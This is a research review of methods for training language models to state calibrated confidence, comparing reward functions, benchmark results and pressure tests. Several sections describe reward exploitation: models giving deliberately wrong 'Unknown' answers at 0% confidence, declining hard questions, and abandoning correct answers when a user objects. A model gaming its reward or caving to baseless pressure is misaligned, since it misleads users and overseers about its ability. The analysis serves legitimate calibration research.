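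It is less clear whether its calibration got worse. Over five maths benchmarks, the ECE of its token probabilities fell from 31 points to 25, because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. The evidence for growing overconfidence is that positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 31 points to 36. Under the paper's formula, this measure can't exceed ECE as it does here, so the two figures must come from different calculations. The loss of spread is better supported, since the AUROC of the model's stated confidence also fell, from 0.61 to 0.53.

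### A penalty that favours the true probability

To give the model a reason to report its real chance of being right, the reward has to depend on the number it reports. Suppose the model's answer is right with probability $p$ and it reports confidence $c$. Under a squared-error penalty, it loses $(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. The expected loss is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

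The last term doesn't depend on what the model reports. The term before it is zero when $c=p$ and positive otherwise, so the model scores best by reporting the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and the squared error here is the Brier score for a single answer.

Some penalties that look sensible are not proper. The table gives the expected squared error and the expected absolute error for a model that is right 60% of the time. The absolute error is $1-c$ for a right answer and $c$ for a wrong one.

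| Reported confidence | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a model is right 60% of the time, its average squared error is 0.24 when it reports 60% confidence and 0.40 when it reports 100%. Its average absolute error is lowest when it reports 100%, so a model trained on absolute error would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

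The squared error can't be the whole reward, however. A model that honestly reports 60% loses 0.24 on average, but it could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, report 0%, and lose nothing. To prevent this, Damani and colleagues add the correctness reward back in. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]-\bigl(c-\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]\bigr)^2,$$

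where $\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward works out as $p^2-(c-p)^2$. The best report is still $c=p$, and an honest model then earns $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. At 60% it earns 0.36, compared with zero for the deliberate mistake.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer, write a short analysis of its uncertainty and then state its confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from some questions so that the model would meet different degrees of uncertainty. They trained another version on 15,000 maths problems.

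They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with a separate classifier that predicts whether the correctness-trained model's answers are right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 56.1% | 39 points | 0.56 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 72.9% | 26 points | 0.47 |
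| Correctness plus classifier | 63.0% | 7 points | 0.66 | 72.9% | 10 points | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 72.7% | 10 points | 0.67 |

The figures for correctness-only training on HotpotQA are what a model would get by reporting 100% confidence every time. With 63% accuracy, such a model has an ECE of 37 points and an AUROC of 0.50. RLCR reduced the ECE to 3 points and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Its AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model didn't just report its average accuracy for every question. On maths, RLCR and the classifier had the same ECE, but the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

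Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the correctness-trained model had to write the same analysis of its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 3 points to 9. (On other kinds of question, calibration improved but the errors stayed large.)

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. Their reward is $2c-c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward written differently. On factual questions, ECE fell from 38 points to 5, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

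They also compared this reward with methods that take less compute. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence with a single temperature roughly halved its ECE, from 36 points to 19, but 69% of its wrong answers still had a confidence above 50%. Supervised fine-tuning on target confidences brought that share below 9%, but the model then got fewer questions right. With the calibration reward, ECE was 4 points, only 3% of wrong answers had a confidence above 50%, and accuracy was higher than with any of the other methods.

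Guo and colleagues also compared the model's token probabilities before and after training, and found that nearly all of the change was at the digit for the confidence score. This fits Miao and Ungar's conclusion that models already have some information about their accuracy but fail to report it.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues are less optimistic about combining accuracy and calibration in one reward. They offer a proof that, for an overconfident model, a training step that increases accuracy works against one that reduces calibration error. The proof assumes that the model's more confident responses to a question tend to be correct. Training for accuracy makes those responses more likely, which raises average confidence further, while training for lower confidence makes them less likely, which reduces accuracy.

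But the proof assumes a fixed accuracy when deriving how to reduce the calibration error. Accuracy actually rises when probability moves from wrong responses to right ones. Confidence can't rise by more than accuracy does then, so the gap between them can't widen. If the calibration error is the squared gap, accounting for the change in accuracy removes the conflict. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a combined reward like RLCR's must reduce accuracy.

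RLCR may still slow learning for another reason. The difference between its rewards for a right and a wrong answer is $(2c-c^2)-(-c^2)=2c$. At 10% confidence, getting the answer right is worth only 0.2 more than getting it wrong, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. On hard problems, where confidence should be low, the model would then have less to gain from finding the right answer. (GRPO can rescale rewards within each group, which would offset some of this.)

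Ma, Wen and colleagues propose Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which separates the training signals for correctness and confidence. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward affects only the tokens before the marker, and the confidence reward affects only those after it. The confidence target combines whether this answer was right with the fraction of the group's sampled answers that were right. That fraction is less noisy than a single outcome, but it is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't train the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

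They trained Qwen3-8B with each method and averaged the results over five maths benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, no confidence requested | 60.4% | Not applicable |
| Correctness only, confidence requested | 57.4% | 37 points |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 14 points |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 13 points |

RLCR was 1 point less accurate than the other model that had to state its confidence, and 4 points less accurate than the model in the top row, which didn't have to. The 1-point gap comes entirely from AIME 2024 and 2025, two sets of competition problems with only 30 questions each. On the other three benchmarks, RLCR was the more accurate of the two models that stated their confidence. On one set of programming problems, though, its accuracy was 27%, against 32% for correctness-only training.

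The better evidence for separating the signals comes from testing DCPO without this separation. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE doubled from 13 points to 26. Separation therefore seems to help, although the results from Damani and colleagues and from Guo and colleagues show that a combined reward doesn't always reduce accuracy. Work on this trade-off continues. *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning, aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy".

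### Which rewards a model can exploit

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues published *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, the widest comparison of such rewards so far. They describe a reward by two functions of the reported confidence $c$, with $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. A model should expect to earn the most by reporting its confidence honestly, and an honest model should earn more when it is more likely to be right. If the second condition fails, the model can gain by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting almost no confidence.

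For some rewards, this raises the model's expected reward only when its chance of being right is below a threshold. The table gives the threshold for five rewards and Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the hardest modified HotpotQA questions after training with each.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Deliberate mistakes pay when the chance of being right is | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | Never | 21.0% |
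| RLCR | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | Never | 20.3% |
| Doubled squared error | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | Below 50% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | Below about 65% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | Anything below 100% | 0.0% |

The models behaved much as the theory predicts. Under the doubled squared error, one model attempted the same question eight times. It answered "Unknown" or something similar six times, with 0% confidence, and guessed twice, with 60% or 70% confidence. The same reward did less harm on easy questions, where accuracy was 53% instead of 63%.

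Rewards that can't be exploited this way still behave differently in practice. The proper ones all have their optimum at the true probability, but some penalise overconfidence more heavily and others penalise underconfidence more heavily. The trained models' errors tended to be in the expected direction. Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, was overconfident by 59 points after correctness-only training and underconfident by 6 points with the RLCR reward. A stronger penalty on overconfidence could also reduce accuracy. On medium-difficulty maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 39% with correctness-only training and 38% with RLCR, but only 23% with the reward that penalised overconfidence most.

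RLCR didn't entirely prevent models from giving up, either. On the hardest questions, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 25% of the time after RLCR training, compared with 6% after correctness-only training. This may be because an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of only $0.1^2=0.01$, so the model has almost nothing to gain by trying.

Tan and colleagues also note that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute error. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question and can't tell which of its answers are right, and the target for its confidence averages the group's accuracy with the outcome of the single answer. The target is then 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one. Reporting 80% gives an expected error of 0.20, which is lower than the 0.24 from reporting the honest 60%. DCPO did well in its paper's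 tests, but its reward doesn't guarantee calibration.

Some runs probably failed simply because the model treated the confidence scale of 0 to 100 as a scale of 0 to 10. While Qwen2.5-3B was training on the modified HotpotQA questions, its average confidence settled near 10% for hundreds of steps, even as its accuracy improved. In one example, the model wrote that its answer came directly from a source in the prompt, which was true, and then reported a confidence of 10.

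The RLCR reward could have reinforced this mistake, because reporting 10% is penalized less on average than reporting 100% whenever the true probability of a correct answer is below 55%. But the mistake also happened in a run with the correctness-only reward, which doesn't depend on the reported confidence. Most of the repeat runs didn't have the problem, and Tan and colleagues left the failed ones out of their main results. The problem wasn't visible in the accuracy of the failed runs.

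### Can right/wrong labels teach calibration?

All of these methods learn from labels that record only whether an answer was right. Nair and Sinaga (2025) claim in *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision* that this can't work. According to their theorem, if the true probabilities take more than two values, no model trained on such labels can have both an ECE below 10 points and a standard deviation of confidence above 15 points.

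A model trained on many similar questions can learn how often it gets them right, even if each answer is only labeled right or wrong. One argument to the contrary is that such a label carries at most one bit of information, which isn't enough to specify a confidence level. That is true of a single label, but training uses many. Similarly, one coin toss is little evidence of whether a coin is biased, but 10,000 tosses are enough to estimate the bias to within about one percentage point.

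Nair and Sinaga argue mainly from the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model's confidence. Under squared error, every right answer pushes the confidence $c$ towards 100% in proportion to $1-c$, whether the model had a 60% or a 90% chance of being right. They conclude that all right answers end up with the same confidence.

The model reports its confidence before its answer is graded, so training on questions it gets wrong also changes the confidence it reports on similar questions it gets right. Suppose it reports 60% on ten similar questions and gets six right. The six right answers push the confidence up with a total force of $6\times0.4=2.4$, and the four wrong ones push it down with a force of $4\times0.6=2.4$, so the forces cancel at 60%. For questions that the model gets right nine times in ten, they cancel at 90%, so the model keeps reporting different confidence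 for the two groups.

The paper itself contains evidence against the theorem. One of its lemmas proves that squared error is smallest when confidence equals the true probability. In an experiment with synthetic medical data, ordinary training on right/wrong labels gave an ECE of 1.9 points and a standard deviation of 20 points, which passes both tests that no model could pass if the theorem were true.

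Several of the reported failures have other causes. The published code for "negative reward" training gives a weight of 0.5 to the squared error on right answers and 2.0 on wrong ones. With those weights, the best report for a model that is right 60% of the time is

$$c=\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+2\times0.4}\approx 27\%,$$

so the severe underconfidence that Nair and Sinaga observed is what this reward asks for. Another failure was on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that their models classified with more than 99% accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model with that accuracy can't have a standard deviation above about 10 points, because nearly all of its confidences have to be close to 100%. It would fail their test for being too accurate.

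A reward that depends only on correctness gives the model no reason to report one confidence level over another, and a reward with unequal weights teaches it to report the wrong one. A proper scoring rule avoids both problems, provided there are enough labels and the model can tell easier questions from harder ones. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a case where this can be checked directly. If a model samples one option and receives 1 or 0 for the outcome, minus the probability it gave that option, its average training step follows the gradient of the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule.

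When labels are scarce, training can still make a model's confidence scores lose their spread, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* reports. This loss closely resembles the collapse that Nair and Sinaga describe, but it can be fixed with more labels.

### Neutral training questions

The questions in these experiments are nearly all neutral. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both made some questions harder by removing evidence, but no user in the prompts demands certainty or disputes the answer. The models also state their confidence in the same reply as the answer, before a user could object.

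A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence only on the prompts used in training. These models were never scored in training on the confidence they report after a user objects to an answer without giving evidence.

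## Whether calibration learned on easy questions holds on hard ones

When a model answers harder questions than the ones it trained on, its accuracy falls, and it stays calibrated only if its confidence falls by the same amount. In most experiments its confidence falls too little, even when nobody pressures it.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists described this pattern in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues looked for it in eleven language models from 2024 and 2025, and preregistered their main analyses. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they were much more accurate, all except Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident.

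These question sets also differ in subject and format, so the researchers wrote a test called LifeEval that let them change only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at which the person will die. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers can compare the stated probability with the true one, which US life tables give for any guess.

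When the guess had to be within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points between the two versions, while confidence rose by 46.

Some models adjusted their confidence for difficulty much better than others. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew as the best achievable probability fell. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of almost exactly 1, reported about 80% confidence on average and hardly adjusted it for difficulty. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on the same base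 model, but their slopes were 0.05 and 0.78 respectively, which suggests that training a model to reason can help.

LifeEval is a favourable test, though, because its questions, unlike trivia questions, specify how precise the model's guess must be.

### How a weak response to difficulty produces the effect

Suppose a model's confidence is correct on questions that it gets right 70% of the time, but moves only half as far as its accuracy does. If its accuracy is $a$, its confidence is

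$$c=0.7+0.5\,(a-0.7).$$

| Accuracy | Confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 10 points underconfident |
| 70% | 70% | None |
| 30% | 50% | 20 points overconfident |

A model might answer easy questions with 90% accuracy and 80% confidence, and hard questions with 30% accuracy and 50% confidence. On a test with two easy questions for every hard one, its mean accuracy and mean confidence would both be 70%, so it would show no overconfidence on average. On a test with two hard questions for every easy one, its mean accuracy would be 50% and its mean confidence 60%. It would then be overconfident by 10 points, even though its accuracy and confidence on each type of question were the same as before.

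Confidence may respond weakly to difficulty because the model can't tell which questions are hard. If a model couldn't distinguish the easy questions from the hard ones in the first of these tests, the best it could do would be to report 70% every time. It would then be calibrated on the test as a whole, but 40 points overconfident on the hard questions and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones. A model can therefore show the hard-easy effect even after successful calibration training, but its calibration holds only for that mix of questions.

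Michael and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. It can't fully account for the LifeEval results, because every question there states the required precision. Some of the models must have made too little use of that information.

### What a model learns about its own accuracy

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, using its average accuracy on each type of problem as the target. The model remained moderately calibrated on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers. However, the questions with several right answers were easier for GPT-3 than its training problems, so only part of the test covered harder questions.

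Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from this kind of training. They trained a copy of each of ten small open models to predict the original model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions before it answered. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories from those used in training. The original models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read off the probability of every option and use that of the right one as the model's accuracy on the question.

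Before training, the percentages that the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. (The trained copies gave their predictions through a small added layer that reads the model's internal activity, so the way of asking changed too.)

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. If the $M$ options have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, then

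$$\text{consistency}=1+\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k\log p_k}{\log M}.$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy on the question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong. Consistency is 0.88 in both cases, so a model that bases its confidence on consistency would be equally confident in both.

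The trained models based their confidence largely on consistency when the test questions were far from their training data. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on different medical topics, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It predicted high accuracy on many questions where its actual accuracy was close to zero, because it chose the same wrong option almost every time. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions.

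On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 individual test questions, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, the more the predictions resembled consistency.

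Consistency is a reasonable guide to whether a competent model's answer is correct, because such a model usually gives the same answer repeatedly when it has learned the right one. Consistency fails as a guide when the model has learned something false, since a firmly learned falsehood can produce the same internal signal as a fact. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors from its internal signals alone. It can still learn from right/wrong labels that it does badly on a particular kind of question, but in these experiments what it learned applied mainly to questions similar to those it was trained on.

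Errors that a model repeats across samples are not rare. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' answers to 100 trivia questions with three further samples of each answer. All the samples agreed on four of one model's nine errors and on two of the other's eight. These proportions are rough because there were only 17 errors in total. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79, so stated confidence can contain useful information that agreement between samples does not.

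Yax and colleagues varied the questions' distance from the training data, which isn't the same as difficulty. Calibration might hold on a hard question in a familiar subject but fail on an easy one in a new subject. Their result is most worrying for questions built around a common misconception, which are likely to produce consistent errors. A model trained only on ordinary questions may not have learned to lower its confidence on these.

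### Harder maths problems

RLCR, the training reward that combines correctness with the squared error of the confidence, doesn't remove the hard-easy effect. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used it to train Qwen3-8B on maths problems. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and MinervaMath, a harder set of university-level science and maths problems. Accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath, but average confidence was only 10 points lower.

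They trace the problem to the confidence levels that models report before this training begins. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only the reports that a model actually makes. If the model reports confidence level $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that level's score (its logit $\eta_i$) is

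$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for reporting that level and $J$ is the average reward over all levels. A level that the model reports once in a thousand responses gets a very weak push, even if it would earn a much better reward.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 20 times out of 50, its right answers have a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. Across all 50 answers, the targets still average 40%, the question's success rate. They then choose the same number of examples for every confidence level, so the model practises reporting low confidence as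 often as high. It learns to imitate reasoning only from examples with right answers.

The table adds GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and AIME 2026, a recent competition.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before training | ECE before training | ECE after CalibSFT only | ECE after RLCR only | ECE after CalibSFT, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94% | 3 points | 31 points | 6 points | 3 points |
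| MATH-500 | 85% | 13 points | 14 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| MinervaMath | 48% | 48 points | 17 points | 23 points | 12 points |
| AIME 2026 | 43% | 48 points | 9 points | 23 points | 12 points |

CalibSFT alone greatly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on the two hard sets, but it raised ECE on GSM8K from 3 points to 31. Accuracy on GSM8K is near 95%, which leaves almost no room for overconfidence, so nearly all of this error must be underconfidence. The balanced training examples have an average target of about 50%, which probably lowered the model's confidence on all questions. That would help on sets where accuracy is below 50% and hurt on easy ones. Applying RLCR afterwards corrected the error on GSM8K and kept most of the improvement on the hard sets.

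Over eight maths benchmarks, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 with RLCR alone to 0.96 with CalibSFT first, so the combination did more than lower confidence uniformly. On MinervaMath, the AUROC also rose from 0.62 to 0.73, meaning that the model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues tried CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods on 16 benchmarks, and ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations. With DCPO, which trains the answer and the confidence separately, ECE rose from 10 points to 15 on AIME 2026 and from 2 points to 14 on DROP, a reading benchmark on which the model was right about 80% of the time. But AUROC on DROP improved from 0.59 to 0.76. The model trained without CalibSFT had a low ECE on DROP because its confidence happened to cluster near its accuracy.

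### From maths to other subjects

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change of subject. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems with numerical answers. The models reported their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first report was the model's success rate across its attempts at that question, and the target for the second was whether that particular answer was right.

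The table gives results for the later report. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions chosen because models often got them wrong.

| Questions | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, similar to training | 78% | 3 points | 0.81 | 82% | 2 points | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 8 points | 0.81 | 57% | 11 points | 0.86 |
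| GPQA | 38% | 9 points | 0.59 | 58% | 3 points | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 30 points | 0.67 | 5% | 40 points | 0.67 |

The larger model's result on GPQA is the best evidence here that calibration can hold on harder questions. Its accuracy was 24 points lower than on maths, but its ECE stayed near 3 points. The smaller model's average confidence also followed its accuracy fairly well on GPQA, but its confidence on individual questions barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

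Neither model was close to calibrated on SimpleQA. An ECE of 30 points at 5% accuracy implies an average confidence between 25% and 35%. Reporting 5% on every question would have been much better calibrated. For the 7B model, this was still better than the other methods. On the same questions, Finlay and colleagues measured an ECE of 55 points after RLCR and 79 points after training on correctness alone.

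A model can look calibrated on familiar questions even when its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. One of the comparison methods asks for confidence only before the model reasons. On maths, the 30B model trained this way had an ECE of 2 points, as good as CALIBER's, but an AUROC of only 0.51, barely better than chance. Its ECE was 18 points on TriviaQA, 19 on GPQA and 76 on SimpleQA. All four ECEs are what one would expect if the model reported about 80% confidence on every question. That would look calibrated on maths, where its accuracy was 83%.

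Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets, so that the early report had to predict the individual answer and the later one the success rate. On maths, the swap slightly improved the 7B model's ECE, from 2.8 points to 2.4. But on the other three sets it made calibration worse in both models, and raised the 30B model's ECE on TriviaQA from 11 points to 26. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the early report teaches a model to recognise signs of difficulty in the question itself, but they haven't tested this directly. A developer who tested the 7B model only on maths would have chosen the version that transfers worse.

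### Using an easy-question threshold on hard questions

Many systems use confidence only to decide whether to answer. They answer if it is above a threshold, and otherwise decline or pass the question to a person. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing that threshold. The developer tries different thresholds on labelled questions and picks the lowest that keeps errors under a target, with a margin for the limited sample. The method's guarantee assumes that later questions come from the same mix as the labelled ones.

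Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, tested what happens when they don't. Their systems sampled 16 solutions to each maths problem and took a vote in which solutions with better quality scores counted for more. The confidence was the winning answer's share of the vote. The target limited how often the system answered wrongly, as a share of all questions. For a target $\alpha$ and $n$ labelled questions, the threshold must satisfy

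$$\frac{\text{wrong answers above the threshold}}{n}\le\alpha-\frac{1-\alpha}{n}.$$

With a 10% target and 200 questions, the method allows 19 wrong answers. The thresholds were set on GSM8K and then used on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH | Wrong answers given on MATH | Wrong answers after resetting on 25 MATH questions | MATH questions answered after resetting |
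|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 91% | 59% | 41% | 6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 87% | 62% | 26% | 8% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73% | 72% | 7% | 5% | 62% |

For the DeepSeek model, the threshold let through about 70% of the wrong answers on both sets. The model gave almost three times as many wrong answers on MATH, so almost three times as many got past the threshold. Qwen3-1.7B was about equally accurate on both sets, and its errors stayed within the target.

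A threshold set on hard questions can make a model decline easy ones it would get right. With a threshold set on MATH, Gemma answered only 9% of GSM8K questions, though it would have got 91% right if it had answered them all. Factors other than difficulty also matter. Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more accurate on GSM8K than on MATH, yet with a threshold set on MATH it answered 14% of the GSM8K questions wrongly.

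Resetting the threshold on 25 labelled questions from the new set brought the average error back under 10% in every case, but the model then answered fewer hard questions. With 50 or 100 labelled questions, the average error exceeded the target in some cases, by at most 1.6 points. The method controls errors on average over possible samples, so a developer with one set of 25 questions could still get a bad threshold.

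*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) requires a stronger guarantee, with 95% confidence that the chosen threshold keeps errors to at most 10% of the answers given. Twenty-five labelled questions can never be enough for this, because a system with a true error rate of 10% would answer all 25 correctly with probability $0.9^{25}\approx 7\%$, which is more than the permitted 5%. The guarantee needs at least 29 answers without an error.

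Salem and colleagues also tested a milder shift, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and school science questions. They set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 9% to 11% of trials without the shift. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could itself have produced these failures. But when they sorted the questions by another model's confidence, the error rate still exceeded 10% in 31% to 39% of trials. Under this second definition, a threshold set only on easy questions gave Qwen3-4B an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones.

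Changing the prompt had a similar effect even though the questions stayed the same. A threshold set with the standard prompt gave Qwen3-4B an error rate of 7.3%. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the same threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%. A new threshold reduced this to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

### What transfers, and why pressure needs its own test

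Neither a model's ranking of its answers by confidence nor its average confidence transfers reliably to harder questions, though the ranking often transfers better. On PopQA, a set of factual questions of which the maths-trained Qwen3-8B answered only 21% correctly, the RLCR version ranked its answers fairly well (AUROC 0.77) but had a calibration error (ECE) of 48 points. On GPQA, the 7B CALIBER model's average confidence was fairly close to its accuracy, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

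A model's average confidence is easier to correct than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. With some labelled hard questions, a developer can lower all the confidences or reset a threshold. Neither change affects how the answers rank by confidence, so a model that is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones needs better information or more training.

A model has good reason to be less confident when a question is harder, but not to change its confidence when a user demands certainty. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, and pressure doesn't change its answers. The table compares calibrated confidence with two kinds of miscalibration.

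| Reported confidence | Easy, neutral | Easy, pressured | Hard, neutral | Hard, pressured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| The same for every question | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Lower whenever the user objects | 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% |

A calibration test needs questions of varying difficulty, both with and without pressure from the user. A model that always reports 65% confidence would pass a test that measured only changes under pressure, and neutral questions alone would not reveal that a model loses 30 points of confidence whenever the user objects.

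Pressure can also change a model's answers, perhaps more often on hard questions. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma was more likely to abandon an answer when its initial confidence was low. The paired test therefore needs both easy and hard questions, with separate results for each.

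## Deciding what the model should report under pressure

Before training a model on pressured questions, developers have to choose which response to reward. Calibration alone is not a sufficient goal, because a model can give up half of its correct answers and still be calibrated.

### Calibrated, robust, or both

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A user replies "I am sure you are wrong" to every answer. The model abandons 33 of its 60 right answers and corrects 3 of its 40 wrong ones, which leaves it with 30 right answers. If it now reports 30% confidence in each answer, it is calibrated, but it has still given way to a user whose replies gave no information about which answers were wrong.

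A second model also gets 60 right, keeps every answer under the same pressure, and still reports 60%. It is both calibrated and robust, where robust means that pressure doesn't change its answers. Neither property implies the other:

| Behaviour under pressure | Confidence matches accuracy | Confidence doesn't match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way, 30% right | Reports 30%: calibrated only | Reports 60%: neither |
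| Keeps its answers, 60% right | Reports 60%: both | Reports 95%: robust only |

A model that gives in to pressure can score better than one that keeps its answers when only confidence is measured. Its Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the model that keeps its answers and reports 60% confidence (lower is better). Training on pressured questions therefore has to reward correct answers as well as calibrated confidence, as RLCR does on neutral questions.

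### Four possible targets

Let $c_0$ be the model's confidence in its answer to the neutral question. A developer could ask for any of the following under pressure:

| Target | Rule | After a bare objection | After evidence against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral confidence | $c=c_0$ | 60% | 60% |
| Lower confidence on any attacked input | $c=\lambda c_0+(1-\lambda)/K$ | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Measured accuracy of the pressured answers | $c=\text{right}/\text{total}$ | 30% if the model gives way, 60% if it doesn't | Whatever the accuracy turns out to be |
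| Confidence that moves only with evidence | Bayes' rule (below) | 60% | 33% |

The neutral confidence is the easiest target to collect, since the developer only has to record it in the neutral run. But it preserves any calibration error the model already had. A model that reports 90% confidence when it is right 60% of the time will learn to report 90% under pressure too. The neutral confidence also applies only to the original answer. If the model switches answers as in the example and still reports 60%, it is overconfident by 30 points.

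In the rule for lower confidence, $K$ is the number of possible answers and $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0 as the attack gets stronger. The table uses four answers and $\lambda=0.5$. With those values, a model that keeps its answers would be underconfident by 17.5 points, and any user could lower its confidence in any answer just by objecting.

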